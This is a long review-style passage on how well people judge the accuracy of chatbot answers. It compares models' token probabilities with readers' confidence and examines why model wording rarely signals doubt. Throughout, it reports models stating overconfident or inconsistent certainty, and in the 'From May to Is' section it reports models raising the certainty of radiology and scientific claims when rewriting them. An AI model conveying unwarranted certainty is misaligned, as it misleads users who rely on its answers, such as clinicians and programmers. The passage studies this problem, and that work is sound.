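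Participants were native English speakers living in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Forty-one people rated answers from GPT-3.5, 39 from PaLM 2, and 42 from GPT-4o mini. Each person rated 40 answers, so each answer got about five ratings. The team paid $8 for the multiple-choice version and $5 for the trivia version, or about $12 an hour, which implies roughly a minute per multiple-choice question.

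For each question, the multiple-choice groups first gave the probability that the model's answer was right, then picked an answer themselves, using their own knowledge and the model's response. The trivia group gave only the probability. The researchers told them not to look anything up, and dropped the second step so they wouldn't be tempted to. At the end, all participants estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each topic.

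### The size of the two gaps

| Model and questions | ECE, model | ECE, people | Overconfidence error, model | Overconfidence error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.064 | 0.220 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.098 | 0.229 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.008 | 0.084 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

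People scored worse than the models on every measure. The calibration gap on multiple choice was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, but on trivia it was only 0.024.

The multiple-choice gap comes mostly from people trusting the answers too much. Steyvers and colleagues report that participants gave GPT-3.5's answers an average 77% probability of being correct, but 55% were correct. For PaLM 2, the average was 75%, and 50% were correct. Both models' own confidence was also too high, though by less.

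On trivia, the calibration errors of GPT-4o mini and the participants are about the same size but in different directions. GPT-4o mini's confidence was somewhat too low, and its overconfidence error is close to zero. The participants' overconfidence error is ten times as large. So the small calibration gap doesn't mean that people had picked up on the model's confidence.

The discrimination gap is large for all three models, at 0.162 for GPT-3.5, 0.144 for PaLM 2 and 0.188 for GPT-4o mini. Participants did only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

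The models' AUCs are typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUCs for models' confidence on realistic factual questions and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. (The review uses "discrimination gap" differently, for the distance between those figures and a perfect score.) The gap in the Irvine data therefore reflects how little people got out of the explanations, rather than unusually informative models.

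### What participants could add themselves

Participants in the multiple-choice groups picked their own answers, which gave them a chance to make up for a misleading explanation with their own knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues pooled these picks with those from Experiment 2, in which other participants read altered explanations of the same kinds of questions.

Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, so their accuracy was close to the model's. They scored 51% to GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% to PaLM 2's 47%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

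Participants did better than guessing, though. These figures imply that the answers they accepted were right about 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. Of every 100 answers they rejected, 61 were wrong, and participants replaced 33 of those with the right option. That is a little over half, whereas picking at random from the three remaining options would have succeeded a third of the time, so participants knew something about the subjects. But they also rejected 39 right answers, more than the 33 wrong ones they corrected.

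Self-rated expertise made no detectable difference to how well participants judged the answers. The median participant expected to get between 30% (high-school physics) and 45% (high-school world history) of similar questions right, depending on the topic. For each topic, the researchers compared people who expected to score above 50% with those who expected less. With GPT-3.5's answers, the first group had an AUC of 0.600 and the second 0.579, and their calibration errors were 0.289 and 0.292. The Bayes factor for the AUCs was below 1, meaning that the data were more consistent with no difference than with a difference. The result was the same for PaLM 2's answers. This is weak evidence about real expertise, because the researchers had only self-ratings, and people who expect to score just above 50% aren't necessarily experts.

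A more recent experiment with a stronger model also found that people had little to add to the model's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini and more than 420 people the same questions, on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 69% of the time, and the majority answer of the human raters was right 50% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

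Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model's confidence was lowest and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's on those questions. Most of the gain came where the model's suggestion was correct, and the improvement where it was wrong was not statistically significant. Participants rated their confidence in their own answers rather than in the model's, so the experiment did not measure a calibration gap. It does suggest that people still have trouble catching errors made by models newer than GPT-3.5.

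### Would users still overestimate on the ordinary mix of questions?

Selecting questions to spread model confidence evenly made the set harder, especially for GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy fell from 85% on the full set to 63%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, and PaLM 2's hardly changed. If people's trust in a chatbot is fairly fixed, a harder set of questions will make them look more overconfident, much as the hard-easy effect does to a model's stated confidence. It is unclear whether people would still overestimate accuracy on the full question sets.

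Answering this requires the average human confidence. The published averages for the two multiple-choice models are given above. For trivia, Steyvers and colleagues plot the average without printing the number, but their table of scores is enough to put limits on it.

Average confidence can differ from average accuracy by at most the ECE, because the ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without letting overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. With an accuracy of 63% and an ECE of 0.165, average confidence was at most about 80%.

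The lower limit comes from the overconfidence error of 0.084. This score multiplies each overshoot by the confidence in its bin, which is at most 1, so overshoots must make up at least 0.084 of the 0.165. That leaves at most 0.081 for bins where people were underconfident. Overshoots therefore exceed undershoots by at least 0.003, so average confidence was at least slightly above 63%.

| Model | Accuracy, questions in the experiment | Average human confidence | Accuracy, full question set |
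|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 77% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 75% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | between 63% and 80% | 85% |

The researchers did not run the experiment on the full sets, so the results there can only be inferred. If people's average confidence stayed the same, they would overestimate GPT-3.5 by about 14 points and PaLM 2 by about 24, and underestimate GPT-4o mini by at least 5.

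Average confidence should be slightly higher on the full sets, because participants gave slightly higher ratings to right answers and the full sets contain more of them. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.59 means that right answers scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than wrong ones. If the standard deviation is 20 to 25 points, right answers would get 7 or 8 points more than wrong ones, and raising the share of right answers from 63% to 85% would lift the average by less than 2 points. People would still underestimate GPT-4o mini slightly.

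This calculation assumes that readers would have rated answers to the additional easy questions about the same as the correct answers they did see. People often know the trivia that is easy for a model, so they might have rated those answers much higher. That could close the remaining gap to 85%, but it seems unlikely to produce an overestimate as large as the one on multiple choice.

The evidence supports the claim that users overestimate accuracy for the two older models on exam questions. For GPT-4o mini on trivia, the claim probably depends on which questions were selected. Neither full set is a sample of real chatbot use, and nobody knows how users' confidence and the models' accuracy would compare on the questions people ask chatbots.

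This objection applies less to the discrimination gap. The AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't change just because there are more of one kind. The choice of questions can still affect it by changing which right and wrong answers are compared. Relative to the full sets, the even spread changed the AUC of the models' own confidence by at most 0.07, lowering it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and raising it for PaLM 2. For the gap to vanish on the full trivia set, people's AUC would have to rise from 0.59 to 0.85.

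### Other limits of the experiment

Participants read one explanation and could not reply to it. In a real conversation, a user can ask for a source or ask whether the model is sure. Asking might expose a bad answer or produce another fluent defense of it, and Experiment 1 did not test which is more common. Steyvers and colleagues also point out that they tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so the results may not carry over to longer open-ended ones.

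Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment isolates what people can tell from the text and their own memory. But many users do check answers that matter to them, which makes the results little help in estimating how often people act on a wrong answer. The participants also had no stake in any of the 40 answers, and a nurse checking a dose would presumably read more carefully.

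All participants lived in one country and spoke English as their first language. The team ran GPT-3.5 between August and October 2023 and PaLM 2 in January 2024. Models in late 2026 write differently, and their users have had three more years to learn when to distrust them.

The samples are small but large enough to detect the discrimination gap. One person's AUC from 40 answers has a standard error of about 0.09 if half the answers are right, and averaging over 40 people reduces this to about 0.015. The model's AUC, from 350 questions, has a standard error of about 0.03. The smallest discrimination gap, 0.144, is between four and five times the combined standard error.

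The calibration gap on trivia may be noise. The two ECEs differ by 0.024, while accuracy on a quarter of the 336 questions, or 84, is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

The team computed the human ECE from everyone's pooled ratings, so the typical participant was probably worse calibrated than the table suggests, and the calibration gap for individuals is probably larger. The discrimination gap does not have this problem because the human AUC is an average of individual scores.

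### A later study that measured both

Very few researchers have since compared a model's token probabilities with users' estimates. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest, but it used a puzzle rather than a set of questions. A person, the Helper, can see a target pattern of four pieces. GPT-4.1, the Worker, can see 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern, and places the ones that the Helper describes. If the Helper asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the Worker may place the wrong one and repeat the same vague description in its reply.

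The researchers measured GPT-4.1's internal confidence by the probability it assigned to the number of the piece it placed. Over 554 placements, this probability averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right. The ECE was 0.44, much worse than any model's in the Irvine experiments, and the AUC was 0.64.

The researchers also recruited 210 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific to read recorded games from the Helper's position, and split them into five groups. One group of 41 people saw the Worker's original messages but not the board. On average, this group put the chance that the Worker had placed the intended piece at 78%, when it had done so 36% of the time. Their estimates distinguished right placements from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50), and they would have accepted 79% of the right placements and 78% of the wrong ones. They rated how confident the Worker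 sounded at 86 out of 100, so they discounted its tone a little.

This is strong evidence, from a newer model and another country, that people reading a model's ordinary messages can be badly overconfident. It is weaker evidence for the two gaps, because the 228 turns in the human study were harder than the full set of 554, and Poelitz and colleagues do not report token probabilities for those turns alone. They also measured the model's stated confidence by separately asking GPT-4.1 to divide its probability among the 24 pieces. On the harder turns, this stated confidence had an AUC of 0.5, no better than the readers' confidence, so there was no discrimination gap between the model's stated confidence and the readers'.

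Whether the readers were worse calibrated than the model depends on which measure of the model's confidence is used, its stated confidence or its token probabilities. The readers' average rating was about 41 points above accuracy, so their ECE was at least about 0.41. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.21 on the same turns, at least about 0.2 lower. But if the token probabilities stayed near 97% on these turns, their ECE would have been about 0.6, and the readers would have been better calibrated than the model.

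Another 43 people saw the same messages along with the Worker's board. Their average rating fell to 54%, they rated right placements 27 points higher than wrong ones, and they accepted only 30% of the wrong placements. Their ratings separated right placements from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. The original messages had left out the information people needed to judge the placements.

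The 78% average is also close to the 77% and 75% in the Irvine experiment, although the models were right 36%, 55% and 50% of the time, respectively. Three averages from two studies are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that people start with about 75% confidence in a fluent answer and adjust only slightly. If that is right, users will overestimate models on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, and underestimation will become more common as models become more accurate.

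Poelitz and colleagues also tested two more recent models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, as Workers, but had no access to token probabilities for either.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) made a comparison similar to the Irvine one in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They asked crowdworkers to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small model to predict those ratings. They then used the model to score the wording of other models' answers, and compared those scores with figures from the token probabilities.

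For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the wording had AUCs of 0.47, 0.63 and 0.68 on three sets of factual questions. Perplexity, which is based on the token probabilities of the answer itself, had AUCs of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.81. P(True) had AUCs of 0.49, 0.52 and 0.56, so the wording was a better guide than P(True) on the second and third sets. The crowdworkers judged how sure a sentence sounded, but nobody estimated whether the answer was right, as a reader would.

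### Medicine and coding

No published study in medicine or coding appears to have measured both token probabilities and users' confidence for the same answers. Researchers have measured the two separately.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment with 46 licensed physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each assessed 16 cases with a language model's help, giving 736 pairs of decisions. The invitations did not mention that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong in some cases. The physicians became more accurate with the model's help, but they also followed it when it was wrong. This is a better test of expertise than the Irvine survey because the participants were qualified. But it measures decisions, not confidence, so a physician who accepts an answer at 60% confidence looks the same in the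 data as one who accepts it at 99%.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on clinical questions, including a test in which no correct answer was available. On that test, a LLaMA model stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities gave 28%. The lower figure was much more accurate, since no answer could be right, but a doctor reading the output would have seen only the higher one. No doctors read the answers in the study, so it is unknown how far they would have believed the 97% figure.

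*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true at that point in a program and stops the program if it isn't. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Treated as yes-or-no ratings, these figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.62. That is barely above the Irvine participants' AUC on exam questions, even though the programmers had the relevant skills and could see the code. Low-quality explanations could lower the programmers' accuracy while raising their confidence.

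Token probabilities may not do any better with code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) averages the token probabilities over whole programs and compares programs that pass their tests with those that fail. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, correct programs averaged only 0.007 to 0.012 higher, depending on the model. On BigCodeBench, a second benchmark, two models had higher averages for failing programs than for passing ones, with 0.956 against 0.943 for CodeLlama and 0.920 against 0.897 for QwenCoder. Most tokens in a program probably follow from the syntax or from names already in use, so the average stays high whether or not the logic is right. Measuring a discrimination gap requires a model confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and a plain average of token probabilities hardly does this for whole programs.

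## Why a model's wording does not match its confidence

When a model answers C with a probability of 0.46, the software adds the letter C to the text and discards the probability. In the Irvine experiments, the explanation then came from a second prompt that assumed C was the answer. To express the right amount of doubt, the model would have had to work out again how doubtful C was and choose words to match, which generating text one token at a time does not require.

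Yet models can act on their confidence. In the abstention experiments described above, GPT-4o tended to decline questions on which its token probabilities had been low. Researchers have offered different explanations for why models' ordinary prose reflects so little of this confidence: the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, the model having already given its answer, and models' inconsistent use of hedges.

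### How often models hedge

In the second half of 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). When they asked just the question, 5% of the answers included a phrase signalling how sure the model was. This rose to 16% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when they explicitly asked for a level of certainty.

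Across the prompts that asked for reasoning or certainty, 20% of answers contained a phrase like "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where blind guessing would give 25%. Zhou and colleagues stress the alarming 47% error rate among the answers that expressed certainty, but the 21-point difference in accuracy means that the wording carried some information when an answer expressed certainty or doubt. The larger problem for a reader was that most answers to a plain question expressed neither.

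In a follow-up experiment, 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, and chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Plain openings such as "The answer is" also led them to rely on Marvin nearly 90% of the time, because they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

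Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. In one group, Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another, Marvin gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds, and players averaged only 86% in the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable again. In the third, Marvin needlessly hedged five right answers instead, and players recovered to 98% in the later rounds. Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, so ordinary users would probably do less well.

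ChatGPT still seems to have hedged rarely in 2025. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, cites a test that the *Columbia Journalism Review* ran in March of that year. When given extracts from news articles, ChatGPT misidentified the source 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

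### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good replies. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people marking the answers tend to reject hedged ones, this process could train the model not to express doubt even when the doubt is justified.

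Zhou and colleagues looked for this bias at each stage. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used more phrases of certainty than hedges. LLaMA-2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. The researchers then scored answers about capital cities with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and counted such phrases in four public datasets of human preferences.

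| | Plain | Expresses certainty | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the reward model | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |
| Share of texts that raters chose | | 2.72% | 4.47% |
| Share of texts that raters rejected | | 2.95% | 5.02% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favour of certainty, but their counts suggest that raters most favoured text with no signal either way, which is also what the models mostly write. Phrases expressing certainty and phrases expressing doubt were both a little more common in rejected texts. In head-to-head comparisons, plain text beat both by about 9%, and certain-sounding text beat hedged text by 8%. These differences are small, and they don't show that hedging caused the rejections. If hedged answers were more often wrong or vague, raters had good reason to reject them.

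Later experiments removed that ambiguity by holding the answer fixed. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a high or a low confidence score at random to identical responses. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher score, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response. Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and found that the scores were spread over the range before preference training but clustered near the top afterward.

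They then fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, and used it to train Llama3-8B. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence was 6.4 points lower than with the ordinary reward, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A control model trained with the same requests for confidence but the ordinary reward model was less well calibrated. This is good causal evidence that the reward affects the confidence a model states as a number on request, but the wording of its explanations might respond differently.

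Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated the test on wording with five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a current benchmark of reward models. The researchers wrote each answer in two ways, as "The answer is…" and with a prefix saying that the speaker was not entirely sure. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a blunt wrong answer, but all five scored the blunt one higher. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

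The penalty on hedging was fairly easy to separate from the rest of what the reward models had learned. Fein and colleagues took the average difference in internal activity between hedged and direct answers and subtracted that component. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly, and hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The reward models therefore had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but the blanket penalty had masked it.

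Raters may also favour detail, and a long explanation can look like knowledge. The newer evidence for this is weaker. Fein and colleagues found that the old OpenAssistant reward model favoured padded answers to maths problems, although it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones at normal length. Several newer reward models penalised padding, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the old bias.

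This evidence doesn't show how much of a finished chatbot's tone comes from preference training, because Fein and colleagues did not train language models with their reward models, and developers of commercial systems don't publish theirs. Ulmer and colleagues also cite a contrary result from 2023, in which Tian and colleagues found that preference training made models' token probabilities worse calibrated but their stated percentages better calibrated.

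The training can also make a model's internal confidence less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six tuned open models with their base versions on MMLU, using the probabilities they gave to the answer letters. The average calibration error over all four options was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. Adding the chat format, which marks who is speaking, raised the tuned models' error to 0.22. The study compared models only before and after all of the tuning, so the increase can't be attributed to preference training alone. It still complicates the view that a tuned model is well calibrated internally and only its wording hides this, because tuning changes both.

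### Standing by an answer already given

A model writes its explanation after its answer, so once it has written "C", it will probably give reasons for C, as a person would when asked to justify a choice. If so, the tone of the explanation would depend more on the model having committed to an answer than on how likely that answer is to be right.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested a version of this idea with confidence ratings. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know". The model did not know about the second step when it gave the rating. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed how well it predicted the later decision and how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

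$$\Delta_{DT}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The difference averaged +0.16 for stated confidence over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, but was indistinguishable from zero for calibrated token probabilities. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

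A positive difference doesn't by itself prove that the ratings measure something other than correctness. If a model's rating were an imperfect estimate of whether its answer was right, and the model declined whenever the rating fell below 60, the rating would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings everything that the token probabilities could account for. If the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. In the models without reasoning, it still predicted the decision with a median AUC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

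The model's internal activity gave a similar result. Kumaran recorded activity in Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before it received the instruction to commit or decline. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted whether the model would commit or decline with an AUC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only about 0.66. Shifting the activity along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model declined.

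Four models that do reason before answering showed the same preference for the decision over correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities is less useful for these models because of the problems, described above, with reading a probability at the end of a chain of thought. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where both were available.

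Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied how commitment to an answer affects a model's confidence by changing who appeared to have given the answer. They placed it in either the model's own message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The model was more confident when the answer was in its own message.

| How they asked | Average rise, six open models | Rise, GPT-5.2 |
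|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| A percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

They did this for each of the four options in every question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the model appeared to have given the answers, they added up to between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the user appeared to have given them, they added up to between 135% and 243%. Both ranges are far above 100%, so apparent ownership of an answer adds to a general overconfidence but does not account for all of it.

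The researchers had written the answers into the model's message, and the model would not have picked at least three of the four options. The extra confidence therefore comes from the answer's position in the conversation, not from whatever led the model to choose an answer. A small part of the effect could come from the wording of the percentage question, which used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

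This matches what happens when a model writes a default explanation, where the answer is already its own and it is prompted for reasons. But both studies measured ratings and probabilities, not the tone of written explanations. Nobody seems to have tested tone directly by asking a model to explain the same answer once as its own and once as a user's, then having readers compare the two explanations.

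### Hedges without a fixed meaning

Even if a model hedges, its hedges need to track its confidence. In 2024, Yona and colleagues compared how decisive an answer sounds to people with how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again, and found that the two often diverge. Because they relied on how people interpret the words, a model might still hedge consistently in its own way, for example by using "perhaps" only when its confidence is high. That would mislead readers, but someone who knew the pattern could interpret it correctly.

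Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such a code in 13 models on 11 datasets. Their central measure is marker internal confidence (MIC), the average confidence a model has in the sentences where it uses a particular hedge:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_E|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_E}\mathrm{conf}(a)$$

$\mathcal{A}_E$ is the set of sentences in which the model used the hedge $E$ while answering one dataset, $|\mathcal{A}_E|$ is the number of those sentences, and $\mathrm{conf}(a)$ is the model's confidence in sentence $a$. This confidence is the share of the model's fresh answers that do not contradict the sentence, rather than a token probability. Suppose a model writes "I think" in four sentences, and 9, 8, 7 and 4 out of ten fresh answers do not contradict them. The MIC of "I think" for that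 model and dataset is 0.70.

Liu and Cohan found that a hedge does not keep the same confidence value from one task to another, and that different hedges do not have clearly different values. When they estimated a hedge's value on some questions from a dataset, it differed from the model's confidence on new sentences from the same dataset by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the average difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For several models, the values also rose and fell with accuracy on the dataset, so "probably" indicated higher confidence on an easy test than on a hard one.

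The values were also close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean. For a mean of 0.70, that is a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.20, while confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not distinguish between them any better. The two newest Gemini models had the narrowest spread of the 13 models.

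The models did keep their hedges in roughly the same order across datasets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for one small model. Much of the consistency therefore came from whether a model hedged at all rather than from which hedge it chose. Liu and Cohan also instructed the models to mark uncertainty with at most one phrase per sentence, so these figures describe hedging on request. Models would hedge less in their default prose.

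Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, assessed confidence phrases by whether the answers containing them were right. They used earlier psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase, to build a table of how people read 115 phrases, from "impossible" (0) through "toss-up" (0.50) to "definite" (0.99). Scoring models' answers with this table separated right answers from wrong ones in most cases. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, however, the AUC was 0.41, meaning that its wording tended to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

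Their method, VOCAL, learns a separate table for each model. Every phrase $i$ gets an adjustable value $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and an answer's score $c_y$ is the average of the values of its phrases. The algorithm then looks for the values that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-z\log c_y-(1-z)\log(1-c_y)\right]$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is large when a high score goes with a wrong answer or a low score with a right one. If every answer contained exactly one phrase, the best value for a phrase would be the share of right answers among those containing it. An extra term pulls phrases with similar spelling towards each other, which helps with rare ones.

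With its own table, GPT-4o's AUC on GSM8K rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. On GSM-Hard, VOCAL reached 0.715 for DeepSeek-V3.1, against 0.567 for perplexity, a score based on token probabilities. So the wording can contain usable information about correctness that a reader applying ordinary meanings would miss. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions:

| Phrase | Learned from GPT-4o's record | Human reading |
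|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The order of the phrases is more reliable than their learned values. The values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and all are multiples of 1/31 to within rounding, which suggests a rescaled grid. The 0 for "likely" therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word. But even going by the order alone, GPT-4o's wording would mislead readers, because people take "very likely" as much stronger than "I think", while GPT-4o's "very likely" was the weaker of the two on these questions.

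Duan and colleagues also found that a table learned from one model worked reasonably well on others, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.72, so models seem to share part of their usage. This seems at odds with the narrow spread that Liu and Cohan found, but Duan and colleagues measured correctness, while Liu and Cohan measured agreement among repeated answers. A phrase can go with more errors even if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

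A model may also hedge more or less on the same question depending on the conversation. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models 250 trivia questions while assigning them roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Without a role, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both ways. People also hedge more when speaking to superiors, and models may have picked up the habit from human-written text.

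### From "may" to "is"

In all these experiments, the model had to judge its own confidence before putting it into words. Rewriting a text doesn't require that judgment, because the text already states how sure its author was. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a UC Irvine study co-authored by Steyvers, had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation of a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

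A judge model compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of the original text. On a test set, it agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did. Belem and colleagues call the share of rewrites that changed the certainty "certainty distortion". It ranged from 12.5%, for GPT-5.4 nano simplifying radiology sentences, to 75.3%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewriting findings as news. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Exceptions included Llama 3.3 70B, which lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences.

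When a model repeatedly paraphrased its own paraphrase, the errors could add up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Larger models were not reliably better. A prompt that told the models to preserve certainty and gave two other instructions made increases and decreases about equally common. Even so, about 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the certainty.

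Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they believed each scientific claim, and compared the replies with whether the rewrites made the claim more or less certain. They found no meaningful relation (a rank correlation of about −0.1), so the models were not raising the certainty of claims because they had confidence in them. The shift was larger when the software always picked the most probable next token instead of sampling, and most of the extra changes were increases in certainty. This suggests that in many sentences the surer wording is the more probable one. Belem and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify the cause, and it is unknown whether the models learned this from news writing, preference training or something else.

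### How well each explanation holds up

The best-supported explanation is that preference training penalises hedging. Researchers have found this penalty in older and newer reward models when the answer was held fixed, and changing the reward changed how confident a model said it was. How much the penalty affects the tone of models' default explanations is still a guess. The penalty is a better explanation for the scarcity of hedges than a general preference for boasting, since reward models and raters both favoured plain statements over emphatic ones.

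Commitment is a well-supported account of confidence ratings. Extending it to explanations is plausible but untested. It also can't fully explain the Irvine results, because the same models wrote less certain explanations when prompted to.

Erratic hedging can't explain why a model leaves hedges out, but it limits how much readers would gain if the model included them. Asking for more hedges leaves the choice of phrase to the model, so a developer who wants the wording to match the model's confidence will probably have to choose each hedge based on the confidence figure or train the model to do so. Even then, a hedge helps only if readers take it to mean roughly that level of confidence.

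## How readers turn wording and length into a probability

A reader who doesn't know the subject has little to go on when estimating whether a model's answer is right. The reader can consider the wording, which is usually fluent and may include a hedge, the answer's length, and a prior belief about how often such systems are right.

Fluency is probably the least useful of these cues, because language models write smooth prose whether their answers are right or wrong. It can raise a reader's confidence in every answer without helping them decide which ones to doubt. A general belief that chatbots are reliable has the same weakness. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, discuss automation bias, the belief that machines are infallible, and how overly detailed explanations can increase it. In the experiments above, average ratings stayed near 75% although the models'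 accuracy varied, which would fit a high prior belief in their reliability.

Hedges and length are easier to study because researchers can change them without changing the answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did in Experiment 2.

### Nine versions of each explanation

Sixty people rated answers from GPT-3.5, 60 from PaLM 2 and 59 from GPT-4o mini. As in Experiment 1, each person estimated the probability that the model was right on 40 questions. This time the explanations came in nine versions, combining three hedges with three lengths.

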